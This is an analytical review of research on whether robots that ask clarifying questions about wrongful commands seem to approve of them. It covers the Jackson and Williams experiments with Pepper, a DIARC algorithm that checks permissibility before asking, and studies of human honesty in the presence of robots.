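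Whether a robot without attitudes can imply approval by responding with a question depends on what "imply" means. Under Grice's definition, a speaker who implicates something must think that the hearer can work it out, and such a robot doesn't think anything. Klieber's doctoral thesis, *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, draws on the philosopher Jennifer Saul's distinction between utterer-implicature, which is what a speaker tries to convey indirectly, and audience-implicature, which is what the audience takes the speaker to be conveying. A robot without attitudes produces no utterer-implicature. But its question does imply willingness in a looser sense, because any competent hearer who presumes that the robot is cooperative can infer that willingness from the words and the setting. Jackson and Williams seem to have this sense in mind when they write that robots "unintentionally imply" things.

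The claim that observers infer approval is about people, so it doesn't depend on whether robots have attitudes. Observers may infer approval from a robot that is merely broken, or fail to infer it when it is clearly implied. Only experiments can settle the claim, and several have tested it. The claim also doesn't specify whose approval people infer. Jackson and Williams wonder whether participants in the Pepper experiment concluded that the robot's creator had a good reason to let it knock over computers.

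A robot without attitudes cannot be answerable in the way a person is, but its maker can. According to Lackey, Goldberg bases the pressure to speak up on a general duty not to put others at risk of harm through recklessness or negligence, in this case by misleading them. A manufacturer could breach that duty without approving of violence, simply by failing to prevent a misunderstanding that it could have foreseen and prevented at reasonable cost. The misunderstanding has been foreseeable at least since Williams described it in 2018. But a company would not be answerable for every far-fetched conclusion someone draws from a robot's pause.

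Complicity is a stronger kind of answerability. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that people who stay silent about harassment can be morally complicit in it, because they have failed in an obligation to speak. Extending this to a manufacturer would require showing that it had an obligation to object through its robots. Lackey's view of status offers a possible argument. She holds that a tenured white male professor has a greater duty to object to a sexist remark than his black female junior colleague, because he is more likely to change minds and has less to lose. A company with robots in thousands of offices may also have a lot of influence, but its position is less secure than the professor's, because its customers may not want a robot that corrects them.

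### The capacity excuse as a borderline case

A robot that says "My arm can't lift that" has declined, so nobody can infer that it is about to throw out the notebook. But by the maxim of quantity, the hearer can expect the robot to mention a moral objection if it has one, since that would matter more. The hearer may therefore conclude that the arm is the only obstacle. Tanesini discusses a person who answers an invitation to play squash by showing a heavily bandaged leg. The friend learns that the person can't play, but has no reason to think that they object to squash.

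People are probably more inclined to take an excuse literally from a robot than from a colleague. Among people, an excuse is often a polite refusal. "I'm busy that evening" can mean no, and both sides may know it. An observer might also hear the robot's excuse as a tactful way to avoid rebuking the person who asked. But the observer would have to believe the robot capable of tact, and robots do have real physical limits, such as arms that can't lift some objects.

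If people take an excuse such as "I can't lift it" literally, it implies that the robot would have complied if it could. The excuse then suggests that the act is acceptable, much as a clarification question does. The maker's responsibility depends on whether the excuse is true. If the arm is strong enough and the designers chose the excuse to avoid an awkward moment, they have hidden the real reason for the refusal. When an act is both impossible and wrong, the robot can give both reasons by saying, "I can't lift it, and I wouldn't throw it away if I could." People may dislike this answer, but they could hardly mistake it for approval.

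### The robot as a device awaiting input

A broader objection is that none of this reasoning applies if people see the robot as a device. Grice's principle is about conversation, and Goldberg's presumption doesn't hold outside it. A customer withdrawing cash to buy stolen goods doesn't take the machine's prompt to choose an account as approval. Someone who sees the robot in the same way would take "Alice or Bob?" as a prompt for missing information.

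Jackson and Williams would reply that people tend to treat talking robots as social agents. The robot receptionist's visitors showed that only some people do. The objection may therefore mean that fewer people infer the robot's approval, but it doesn't show that nobody does.

Another reply, which works even for people who see only a machine, is that prompts also carry information. A cash machine that offers two accounts indicates that it will pay out from either. If its screen offered a choice of students to punch, customers would wonder about the people who wrote the menu, though they would not think the machine itself approved of punching. The robot's question can raise the same suspicion about its manufacturer or the employer who installed it. Silence raises much less suspicion, because a device that does nothing when given a bad instruction has not offered anyone a choice.

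## Experiments in which a robot asks a question about a wrongful command

Williams, Jackson and a colleague at the Colorado School of Mines tested in three experiments whether people take a robot's clarifying question as a sign that it is willing to do wrong, and whether the exchange changes what people themselves find permissible. In each experiment, someone tells a robot to damage one of two laboratory computers, and the robot asks which one. The participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They rated how permissible the damage would be before and after reading or watching the exchange.

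### The text experiments

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, asked 47 people to imagine a robot with "some rudimentary ethical training" in front of two computers, described as important laboratory equipment. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, whether the robot would believe this was permissible, and whether it would comply if they asked it to. They then imagined telling the robot "Destroy the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left or the right one, and answered the same questions again.

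| Question | Average before | Average after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1069 |
| Would the robot believe it is permissible? | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1319 |
| Would the robot comply? | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1099 |

The Bayes factors compare the hypothesis that ratings rose with the hypothesis that they stayed the same or fell. The values were above 1000, which leaves little doubt that ratings rose.

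The standard deviation of participants' answers about their own view grew from 1.8 to 2.4. It would have stayed about the same if everyone had moved up by a similar amount, so some people probably changed their answers a great deal and others hardly at all. Even afterwards, the average was slightly on the impermissible side of the scale's midpoint.

The question about compliance is useful because the Gricean argument shows only that the robot is willing to comply, not that it approves. Participants seemed to distinguish the two. Before the exchange, they rated the robot as more likely to destroy a computer on request than to consider doing so permissible. Both ratings rose afterwards, and the gap between them shrank from 1.0 points to 0.6. This is some evidence that people infer approval as well as willingness, though the approval rating started lower and had more room to rise.

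This experiment had no control group, so it can't show why the ratings rose. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore ran a second text experiment with 60 new people. Thirty-one imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer, as before. The other 29 imagined telling it to inspect the computer, and the robot asked which one. Both groups rated the permissibility of destroying a computer before and after the imagined exchange.

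The ratings rose more in the group that read about destruction. The Bayes factor was 9,397.6 for the robot's supposed view and 106.8 for participants' own view. Jackson and Williams also predicted each person's second rating from their first and tested whether knowing which exchange the person had read improved the prediction. For the robot's supposed view, the data were about 1,572 times more probable if the exchange mattered than if it didn't. For participants' own view, they were about 31 times more probable. Both results are strong, but there is much more evidence that people changed their minds about the robot than about the act.

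Williams had already reported preliminary results in the workshop paper that first raised the worry. They seem to come from the same data as the experiment with 47 people, so they don't count as further evidence.

### Pepper and the computers

In the text experiments, participants had to imagine what the robot looked like. For the 2019 experiment, Jackson and Williams filmed a person talking to Pepper. They recruited 60 people and dropped two who, at the end, could not pick out Pepper from pictures of four robots. The remaining 58 reported little experience with robots, with an average rating of 2.0 out of 7.

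Participants first read that robots should behave ethically and should not, for example, intentionally damage people's property. They then watched a 15-second video in which a person says good morning to Pepper and asks whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper replies that it has been running all night and gestures towards one of two computers. This was meant to show that the computers were important.

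In the pretest, participants rated two things from 1 to 7:

1. whether the robot would believe it was morally permissible to knock over one of the computers
2. whether they themselves believed it would be morally permissible for the robot to do so

Each participant then saw one of two ten-second videos, chosen at random. In the control video, the person says "Please inspect the computer", and Pepper asks whether to inspect the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other, the person says "Please knock over the computer", and Pepper asks which one to knock over. Both scripts end with Pepper's question. The posttest repeated the two pretest questions.

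In the pretest, participants clearly thought that knocking over a computer was wrong. The 95% credible interval for their average rating ran from 1.8 to 2.6. For the robot's supposed view it ran from 2.4 to 3.4, so they expected Pepper to agree with them, if a little less firmly. Ratings then rose more among those who saw the video about knocking over a computer:

| Rating | Bayes factor | Effect size (standard deviations) | 95% credible interval |
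|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's supposed view | 331.1 | 1.04 | 0.45 to 1.61 |
| Participants' own view | 309.6 | 1.03 | 0.49 to 1.60 |

(One figure caption in the paper gives 1.51 instead of 1.61, but 1.61 fits the other numbers better.)

An effect of 1.03 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the wrongful request would show a larger rise than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 77% of the time. The ends of the interval correspond to 63% and 87%. This range is wide because each group had only 29 people. Age, gender and experience with robots made no discernible difference, but only a large difference would have shown up in a sample this small.

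Oddly, people's own views changed as much as their beliefs about Pepper's. Someone who learns that a colleague would steal will usually revise their opinion of the colleague more than their opinion of stealing. The order of the questions may have contributed. In the video experiment, participants rated the robot's view and then immediately rated their own on the same scale, so the first answer may have raised the second. In the text experiments, they rated their own view first, and in the one with a control group, the evidence that their own view changed was much weaker than the evidence that their beliefs about the robot's view did.

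### The replication analysis

Jackson and Williams also examined how well the video experiment agreed with the earlier text experiment that had a control group. An ordinary Bayes factor compares "no effect" with "an effect of some unknown size". The second hypothesis is vague, so finding a particular effect supports it only modestly. A replication Bayes factor replaces it with "an effect of about the size that the earlier study found". This prediction is more specific, so a new result close to the old one supports it more strongly.

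The replication Bayes factors were 1773.8 for the view participants attributed to the robot and 2103.5 for participants' own view. Both are several times larger than the ordinary Bayes factors, which means that the effects in the video experiment were roughly the size expected from the text experiment.

The video experiment differed from the earlier one in several ways. People watched a real robot instead of imagining one, and they overheard the exchange instead of imagining themselves in it. The person giving the order also seemed to know Pepper already. When Jackson and Williams compared the people who got the wrongful request in the two experiments, the data favoured "no difference" by about three to one on both questions. They suggest that a robot may influence bystanders as much as it influences the person it is talking to, but say this needs further research. Odds of three to one are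 weak evidence, and two differences between the experiments could have cancelled out, for example if bystanders are less affected but a real robot has more effect than an imagined one.

Given the replication analysis, the rise in ratings is unlikely to have been due to chance. But the two experiments had the same kind of control group, so if something other than the robot's question raised the ratings in one, it probably did so in the other too.

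### The request or the question?

Jackson and Williams concede that the person's request may have raised the ratings, and not Pepper's reply. The control group can't rule this out, because the two videos differed in both the request and the question, as in the invented example with the notebooks:

| Group | What the person tells Pepper to do | What Pepper asks |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Inspect the computer | Which one to inspect |
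| Wrongful request | Knock over the computer | Which one to knock over |

Suppose ratings rose by 1.5 points more in the second group. Pepper's question could account for the whole difference, or the request could. The request could even have raised ratings by 2 points while Pepper's question lowered them by half a point, because hearing the act spelled out again reminded people how bad it was. The experiment would give the same result in each case.

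The request probably had some effect. The person in the videos is polite, knows about Dan's experiment, and calmly asks the robot to knock over a computer, so a viewer may well assume that there is a reason for the request. Jackson raises this possibility in his thesis. The effect may have been stronger in the text experiments, because participants imagined themselves telling the robot to destroy a computer and probably imagined that they had a reason.

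Jackson answers that the pretest ratings were low, which shows that viewers didn't start out thinking the computers were broken or worthless. But they took the pretest before they heard the request, so it can't show what they thought once a sensible-looking person had made it. He suggests moving the pretest to between the request and Pepper's question. The request couldn't then explain any later rise in the ratings, although people who have just given a rating may be inclined to stick to it. Another option would be to show some participants a video that ends before Pepper answers. In a later study, Jackson and Williams kept the request the same and varied only the robot's reply.

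Jackson's short summary of the research, *Toward Morally Sensitive Robotic Communication*, is less careful. It attributes the change in people's judgements to the robot's question and doesn't mention the request as a possible cause.

Jackson and Williams also acknowledge that repeated exposure to the idea of knocking over a computer might have raised the ratings. Both groups encountered the idea in the pretest, but one group then heard it twice more, once from the person and once from Pepper. Independent evidence supports this possibility. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found, in seven experiments with 3,301 participants, that people judge a wrong less severely after repeatedly encountering an identical description of it. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* reports a similar result from everyday life. Researchers texted 607 American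 adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, the participants rated these acts as less unethical than ones they had not seen before.

Repetition therefore pushes ratings in the direction that Jackson and Williams found. It may explain part of the one-standard-deviation difference, but probably not all of it, since two extra mentions in a ten-second video are not much repetition.

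Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Jackson and Williams added the control group partly to address this, but it does not fully solve the problem. People who rate the permissibility of destroying a computer, read about an order to destroy one, and then get the same question again may suspect that the researchers expect a new answer, while people who read about inspecting a computer get no such hint.

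All these alternatives apply to the view participants attributed to the robot as well as to their own. For example, a viewer might think that a colleague who knows Pepper wouldn't ask for something it would refuse to do. Still, a robot's question is direct evidence about the robot, and there is a good explanation of why people would take it as a sign of willingness. So it is reasonable to believe that the question caused at least some of the change in the view people attributed to Pepper. The case that it changed their own moral judgement is weaker.

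### A weaker norm or a new fact

Even if Pepper's question did change people's own judgements, they may have learned something about the computers rather than become more tolerant of damage. Pepper had identified only one computer as running Dan's experiment, and viewers knew nothing about the other. Pepper had also apparently watched over the laboratory all night, so it might have known that the experiment was finished or that both machines were due to be thrown out.

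The text experiments provide some evidence against this explanation. Participants read in the instructions that the computers were important, and the ratings rose anyway. But people could have imagined other facts to make sense of the exchange, such as an emergency in which destroying a computer would prevent something worse.

The wording of the question also makes the results harder to interpret, because participants rated whether it would be permissible *for the robot* to knock over a computer. Some may have thought that a robot does nothing wrong by following an order, and blamed the person who gave it. Their ratings would then rise even if they thought the person in the video was behaving terribly. Nobody asked them whether a human employee could permissibly knock over the computer, or whether the person should have made the request.

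A few more posttest questions could have separated these possibilities. Participants could have estimated what the computers were worth and rated whether it would be permissible to smash a microscope in another laboratory. The microscope ratings should have risen too if the norm against damaging equipment had weakened generally, but not if people had only learned something about these two computers.

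Jackson and Williams conclude only that such questions weaken norms "within the current context", and they list the inferences people might draw about the computers and the robot's creator as a topic for later research. They suggest studying these inferences through open-ended interviews with the robot in the room, because an online survey is poorly suited to learning why people changed their answers.

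### What the experiments did not measure

None of the experiments measured behaviour. Participants had no opportunity to knock over a computer, stop anyone else from doing so, or give orders to a robot. Jackson and Williams write that their findings would be much more concerning if robots turned out to alter behaviour.

The experiments also did not measure whether any effect lasted. Participants gave their second ratings straight after the exchange, and no one contacted them again. The study of headlines shows that researchers can track moral judgements online for a couple of weeks, so a follow-up would have been feasible.

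All three experiments used the same wrong, damage to a laboratory computer. Jackson and Williams chose property damage for the video partly because a scene of personal injury might have brought back painful memories. A robot's question might do less to change norms against violence, since people may hold them more firmly than norms against breaking equipment. All the participants were from the United States. Jackson lists cultural differences and the number of people present among the open questions.

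The robot never stayed silent or refused in these experiments, so they provide no evidence about whether people take silence as approval. A real robot with moral rules might ask which computer the person meant and then refuse to touch it, and the experiments can't show whether that refusal would bring the ratings back down.

Another gap in the evidence is whether a robot that seems willing to do wrong loses people's trust and esteem, as Jackson and Williams expected. Participants in the first text experiment filled in questionnaires about how much they liked and trusted the robot, but Williams and colleagues left the results out of the paper after feedback from earlier reviewers.

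Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the experiments had no human comparison. The experiments also did not include a voice assistant such as Apple's Siri, though the text experiments suggest that one might have the same effect. Readers in those experiments had to imagine the robot's body, yet the ratings rose about as much as they did for Pepper. If a few lines of text are enough, whatever raised the ratings may have little to do with robots. A group that read or watched the same exchange between two people would be easy to add.

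No research group outside Williams's laboratory appears to have repeated any of these experiments. The evidence therefore comes from 165 people, one laboratory and one kind of wrongdoing. The data are online, so other researchers can check the calculations, but no reanalysis can separate the effect of Pepper's question from the effect of the request, because participants heard either both or neither.

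## A robot that checks permissibility before it asks, and its test

Jackson and Williams later tested a repair to the software that had made robots ask such questions. In their experiment, everyone heard the same wrongful request and only the robot's reply varied. They described the repair and the experiment in a 2020 preprint, followed by a longer journal version in 2022.

### The fault in the old design

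The permissibility check is part of DIARC, a software architecture that connects a robot's speech, perception and planning. As far as Jackson and Williams knew, DIARC was the only architecture that could both apply moral rules and ask for clarification.

DIARC turns a spoken command into text and then turns the text into a logical formula. It then works out what the speaker is trying to do, so that "Can you get the ball?" counts as a request rather than a question about the robot's abilities. Next, it finds the object that each phrase refers to, a step called reference resolution. If only one object fits, the command goes to the goal manager, which checks it against the robot's moral rules. If several objects fitted, the old software asked the speaker which one they meant and waited for an answer before sending the command to the goal manager.

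The robot therefore had moral rules and would have followed them, but it applied them too late. If the room had one mug and somebody said "Destroy the mug", the robot refused at once. If the room had two notebooks and somebody said "Destroy the notebook", the robot asked which one to destroy, so it seemed willing to do wrong only because there was more than one notebook.

### The algorithm

The new algorithm runs whenever reference resolution leaves more than one candidate. As Jackson and Williams set it out, it works like this:

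1. List the possible interpretations. For "Could you please point to the box?", the action is "point to X", and each box in view takes the place of X in turn.
2. Simulate each interpretation. The software makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world. Within the copy, it looks for an action or a series of actions that would achieve what the speaker asked for. It checks that no step is a forbidden action or leads to a forbidden state, and that the conditions for each action hold.
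3. Sort the interpretations. Those that pass go on one list. Those that fail go on another, along with the reasons.
4. Respond according to how many passed. If none did, the robot explains why it can't carry out each one. If exactly one did, the robot says it assumes the speaker meant that one, and starts on it. If two or more did, it asks the speaker to choose, and mentions only those.

The simulation covers rules and preconditions but not physics. It counts an action as successful if the robot is in a position to start it, so the robot may still fall over while carrying it out.

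Questions from the repaired robot still imply that it is willing to carry out some version of the request. That implication is now true, because the robot asks only about things it would do. The Gricean argument assumed that the robot considered whether the act was wrong before it spoke, and with the new algorithm it does.

The list of failures includes both impossible and forbidden acts. If the robot has no rule against an act but doesn't know how to perform it, it will explain only that it is unable to do it. The algorithm therefore guarantees a moral reason only when somebody has given the robot the relevant rule.

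### Two notebooks, two vases and a mug

Jackson and Williams demonstrated the algorithm on a simulated robot with five objects in view: a mug, two notebooks (one red and one green) and two vases (one plastic and one fragile). One of the robot's two rules forbade the action of destroying anything. The other forbade the state of having fetched the fragile vase, perhaps because the robot might break it.

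| Command | Permissible interpretations | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the mug" | The mug | Says "Okay" and gets it |
| "Destroy the mug" | None | Refuses because destroying is forbidden |
| "Get the notebook" | Red or green | Asks which one |
| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Refuses for both, with reasons |
| "Destroy the vase" | None | Refuses for both, with reasons |
| "Get the vase" | Plastic only | Says it assumes the plastic one, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and gets the plastic one |

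The commands about the mug don't involve the new algorithm because there is only one mug, so the old software would have handled them the same way. It would also have asked the same sort of question about fetching a notebook. The new algorithm changes what happens when somebody tells the robot to destroy a notebook or a vase, or to get the vase.

"Get the vase" is the least obvious case, because the robot picks the permissible vase and says why it won't get the other one, instead of asking a question or refusing the whole request. A person who wanted the plastic vase gets it without having to answer a question, while the explanation tells anyone who wanted the fragile one that it is off limits.

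### The cash-box experiment

To test how people would react to the new replies, Jackson and Williams recruited 81 Americans on Mechanical Turk and dropped one who failed an attention check. The remaining 80 were aged 23 to 73, and 54 were men. Each watched one of two subtitled videos of a person talking to Pepper. The videos were staged, partly because Jackson and Williams thought it would be unethical to make participants ask a robot for something they believed was immoral.

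In both videos, the person arrives at an office and asks Pepper whether anybody else is in. Pepper says no. The person sits down, remarks that anyone working alone deserves a bonus, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In the control video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green cash box or the red one. In the other video, Pepper says "I cannot steal the green cash box because 'steal' is forbidden action", and says the same about the red one. The software generated both replies, the first with the old method and the second with the new one, which explains the odd grammar.

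Participants then rated Pepper's intelligence, whether they thought it would be morally permissible for Pepper to comply, whether Pepper would think so, and how appropriate Pepper's reply was. All four results went in the direction that Jackson and Williams had predicted:

| Rating | Which group gave higher ratings | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper would think it permissible to comply | Question | 12,924.4 |
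| Pepper's reply was appropriate | Refusal | 7,691.4 |
| Pepper is intelligent | Refusal | 797.6 |
| It is permissible for Pepper to comply | Question | 18.7 |

The evidence about people's own moral judgement is far weaker than the rest. A sceptic who started at 10 to 1 against an effect would end at just under 2 to 1 in favour of it, compared with about 1,300 to 1 in favour for the view participants attributed to Pepper. Jackson and Williams also used one-tailed tests, which consider only differences in the predicted direction. This roughly doubles a Bayes factor when the prediction is right, so a two-tailed test would have given a Bayes factor of about 9 for people's own judgement.

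However, the effects differ much less than the Bayes factors do, because Bayes factors grow very quickly as effects get larger. If the groups were equal in size and the software used its default settings, the Bayes factor of 18.7 for people's own judgement corresponds to a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the 12,924.4 for Pepper's supposed view corresponds to a little over one. A randomly chosen person who saw the question would then find compliance more permissible than a randomly chosen person who saw the refusal about 68% of the time, and would think Pepper finds it more permissible about 79% of the time. The effect on people's own judgement may therefore be fairly large, but 80 people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

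The strong result for the view people attributed to Pepper is unsurprising, because Pepper tells one group outright that stealing is forbidden. The result mainly shows that people listened to the robot and believed it.

In Jackson and Williams's 2019 experiment, by contrast, the effects on the two permissibility ratings were almost equal, perhaps because participants rated Pepper's view first. Participants in the later experiment rated their own view first. But the two experiments also used different requests and replies, so the order of the ratings may not explain the difference.

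### What an identical request can show

The 2019 experiment couldn't separate the effect of Pepper's question from the effect of the request, because both changed together. In the cash-box experiment, both groups saw the same polite person make the same request in the same office. Viewers may have thought that someone so pleasant must have a good reason, or taken the remark about a bonus as a joke, but this should have been equally likely in both groups. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the difference in ratings must come from what Pepper said.

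Repetition can't explain the result either. People tend to judge a wrong less harshly after hearing about it several times. Pepper's refusal contains the word "steal" four times and its question only twice, so repetition alone should have made theft seem more acceptable to the group that heard the refusal.

So a robot's reply can affect how permissible people say a wrongful act is. This is the best evidence so far for moral influence, and it comes from comparing a question with a refusal. But the experiment had no pretest, and no group saw the request without a reply. It therefore can't show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. Invented average ratings, from 0 for impermissible to 100 for permissible, illustrate the problem:

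| What happened | After the request alone | After the question | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question weakened the norm | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| The refusal strengthened the norm | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Both | 28 | 35 | 20 |

Jackson and Williams measured only the last two columns, which are the same in every row. They could have filled in the missing column by showing a third group a video that stopped after the request.

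They conclude that their method "successfully reinforced" the norm against stealing, or at least avoided weakening it as earlier methods had. The first claim assumes that the refusal had an effect. The second assumes that asking the question would have weakened the norm, and the evidence for that comes from the earlier experiments, whose requests were confounded.

A designer choosing between these two replies doesn't need to know whether the question made the theft seem more acceptable or the refusal made it seem less so, since people who hear the refusal find the theft less acceptable either way. But the distinction matters a great deal for the claim that robots weaken norms by failing to refuse. If the refusal accounts for the whole difference, Pepper's question was harmless, and the old robots only missed a chance to do some good.

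The control video also ends too early to be a fair test of the old software. A robot running that software would have waited for the person to choose a cash box and then refused to steal it. Participants saw only the question, so as far as they knew, Pepper might go on to steal the box. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that showing the rest of the conversation might have narrowed the gap, but they doubt it would have closed the gap, because the robot would still have briefly misled people and refusing to steal one box doesn't rule out stealing the other. They add that the new method would be better even if the gap did close, because it reaches the refusal two steps sooner, which is a plausible argument about efficiency but not about morals.

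Participants' own ratings can also be interpreted in more than one way because, as in 2019, the question was whether it would be permissible *for the robot* to comply. Someone who has just heard that stealing is forbidden to Pepper may think Pepper would be wrong to break its own rules, without thinking any worse of theft by people. But "steal" leaves less room for innocent explanations than "knock over" did. Knocking over a computer may be acceptable if it is broken, whereas taking a cash box is only stealing if the person isn't entitled to it.

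Unlike the question, the refusal both declined the request and gave a moral reason, so a bare "No" might have worked just as well. Like the earlier experiments, this one recorded only immediate ratings, not behaviour.

### Where the algorithm falls short

Some commands have too many interpretations to check. In a cluttered building, "Take the thing to the place" could mean hundreds of errands. Simulating them all might take too long, and people wouldn't want to hear them all listed. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot could check the two or three most likely interpretations and ask about those, or say that it doesn't know what "the thing" and "the place" refer to.

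The second suggestion requires no simulation, but it could bring back the original problem. If somebody says "Destroy the thing" and the robot replies that it doesn't know which thing they mean, the robot sounds willing to destroy something once it finds out. When a rule forbids an action regardless of its object, the robot could avoid this by checking the verb before it looks for the object.

The algorithm also gives people the benefit of the doubt. When only one interpretation is permissible, the robot assumes that the speaker meant it. Jackson and Williams admit that this can be wrong, and point out that even children sometimes abuse robots, but they reply that the assumption can't lead the robot into a forbidden act because it has already checked the act it is about to perform. That is true under the robot's rules, but the robot checks only what it will do, not why the speaker wants it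 done. It would therefore fetch a plastic vase for someone who planned to throw it at a colleague.

The assumption can also cause errors with honest speakers. If there is a third vase that the robot can't see, it may bring the wrong one. The assumption also becomes less believable as more interpretations are forbidden. If twenty out of twenty-one are forbidden, the speaker may well have meant one of those twenty. Jackson and Williams recommend considering a confirmation question before the robot acts where mistakes would be serious. They left it out of the standard version because it would slow everybody else down.

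The repair covers only ambiguity about which object or person a phrase refers to. It doesn't resolve whether "Can you punch Shaun?" is a request or a question about the robot's abilities, or whether a speaker said "brake" or "break". The algorithm could handle these cases if the components that interpret speech passed on several possibilities instead of only their best guess.

A more basic limit is that the robot can check requests only against rules that people have written for it. In the video, the person uses the word "steal", which is on Pepper's list of forbidden actions. Real thieves are more likely to say "Get me the cash box". The robot would then ask "The green one or the red one?" unless somebody had forbidden fetching cash boxes, as Jackson and Williams did with the fragile vase. It would still seem willing to help with a theft, even though the algorithm had worked as designed.

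The listed actions were also forbidden everywhere, although many norms depend on the setting. In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore combined DIARC with a planner and a system that recognises places from laser scans. They tested it with a command to report who was in a room, which required the robot to make a noise, take a picture and then report. The planner produced these three steps for a corridor, a laboratory and a study room. For a washroom, where a rule forbade pictures, it found no acceptable plan and identified the conflict between taking a picture and being in a washroom. A robot could give that conflict as its reason for refusing. The test used recorded scans, and the robot didn't carry out the plans. People still had to write the rules and specify where they applied.

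Newer robots that run on language models may need fewer handwritten rules. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), a language model derives rules for each scene from six general principles, such as respecting other people's property. Researchers have given less attention to what a robot's question implies. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proposes a system for choosing whether to act, ask or refuse. It penalises questions about unsafe instructions, but only because a person who insists may get the robot to obey.

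## Experiments on honesty in the presence of a robot

The experiments with the computers and the cash box recorded what people called permissible, whereas experiments on honesty record what people do. In the honesty experiments, people can earn extra money by lying while a robot watches, talks or gives advice, and researchers measure how much they lie. The robot doesn't urge them to take risks, and they can't delegate the lie to an AI system, so they decide for themselves what to report.

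### Measuring lies that nobody sees

People lie less when they know somebody will check their answers, so researchers often use tasks in which nobody can. In a die task, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and some numbers pay more than others. In a coin task, the person reports the result of a toss. The researchers never see the individual results, but they know how often each should come up in an honest group, so they can estimate how much the group lied.

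In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021), 51 people threw a virtual die on an outside website and reported their first throw. The highest payment, 90 cents, was for a five, which 18 people reported.

1. If everyone was honest, each person had a one-in-six chance of reporting a five, so the expected number of fives was 51 ÷ 6 = 8.5.
2. Honest groups of this size would vary around 8.5 with a standard deviation of √(51 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 2.7.
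3. The actual number was 9.5 higher than expected, or about 3.6 standard deviations. An honest group would report 18 or more fives only about once in a thousand tries.
4. About 42.5 people should have thrown something other than a five. If the extra 9.5 fives came from them, about 22% of them lied.

The "once in a thousand" is a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing but chance were at work. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. (Kim and colleagues give 0.04 for this comparison because they used a more conservative test.)

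The calculation can't identify a liar, since any of the 18 may really have thrown a five. It also misses smaller lies, such as reporting a four after throwing a one.

### A robot head across the table

In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty* (2015), Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues used a task that paid people to misreport what they saw. Sixty people in Pittsburgh looked at a square for 1.25 seconds and said which half contained more dots. One half had 15 dots and the other had 14, 12 or 10. For the first 42 rounds, a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one earned 1 cent. For the next 42, choosing the right-hand half earned 10 cents and choosing the left-hand half earned 1 cent, regardless of which had more dots. For the last 42, the left-hand half paid more. The instructions still asked participants to be as accurate as possible.

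Hoffman and colleagues calculated what they call a cheating index by subtracting the share of rounds with a costly error from the share with a profitable one. Honest mistakes should cost people money about as often as they earn it, so the index should be close to zero for an honest person.

A third of the participants did the task alone, a third sat across from an experimenter, and a third sat across from a robot, which was a tablet displaying two eyes on a motorised neck. The robot glanced around the room and looked towards the participant on every fourth movement. The experimenter followed prompts to look around in the same way. Neither the robot nor the experimenter could see the participant's screen.

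People cheated in all three groups. In the 84 rounds that paid for choosing a side, the index averaged 0.286 for people who were alone, 0.199 for those with the robot and 0.201 for those with the experimenter. People who were alone therefore made about 24 more profitable errors than costly ones, compared with about 17 in the other two groups. The difference was worth roughly 60 cents.

The evidence for this reduction is weak. The p-value was 0.05, and Hoffman and colleagues got it by combining the robot and human groups and testing only for a difference in the predicted direction. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.10. A simpler measure, the share of correct answers, showed no difference between the groups. The index may also count some behaviour that isn't quite lying, because someone who can't tell 15 dots from 14 might reasonably choose the side that pays.

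Participants also rated their guilt from 1 to 7, averaging 2.42 with the experimenter, 2.20 alone and 1.50 with the robot. The difference between the robot and the experimenter was just significant, though the overall comparison of the three groups was not. People cheated about as much with the robot as with the experimenter but felt less guilty, which would be odd if the robot had influenced them through their consciences. They also estimated that the robot had looked at them 46% of the time, compared with 27% for the experimenter, although both followed the same pattern of looking. Participants may have seen the robot more as a monitoring device than as company.

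A robot's gaze has not always deterred people from acting dishonestly. *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours*, a doctoral thesis by Petisca (2020), discusses a field study in which a robot watched over a table of snacks in a public place. People stole far more snacks than when a human watched the table. Petisca suggests that people soon ignored the robot because they could see others taking snacks without consequences.

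### Robots that stare, instruct or accuse

In *Cheating with robots* (2019), Petisca, Esteves and Paiva tested whether a robot's behavior affects people's honesty. They told 72 people at a Portuguese university that the study was about predicting the future. Participants silently guessed whether the top or the bottom of a virtual die would show the higher number, threw it, and only then reported their guess. They did this 20 times, and a high enough score earned 5 euros. An honest guesser should be right about half the time.

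Twenty-one people played alone. Another 26 played beside EMYS, a robotic head that tracked their faces and stared at them in silence, with no explanation of why it was there. For the remaining 25, EMYS tracked their faces but also explained the game, announced when ten throws were left, and gave the final score.

People who were alone reported guessing correctly 59% of the time, and those with the instructing robot 58%. Both rates were significantly above the 50% expected by chance, so Petisca and colleagues inferred that these groups cheated. People with the silent robot reported guessing correctly 53% of the time, which could easily be due to chance.

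Petisca and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the three groups directly (p = 0.355), so we can't conclude that the silent robot stopped people from cheating while the instructing one failed to. The silent robot's group made only about one fewer correct guess in 20 than the others, so some of its members may well have cheated too.

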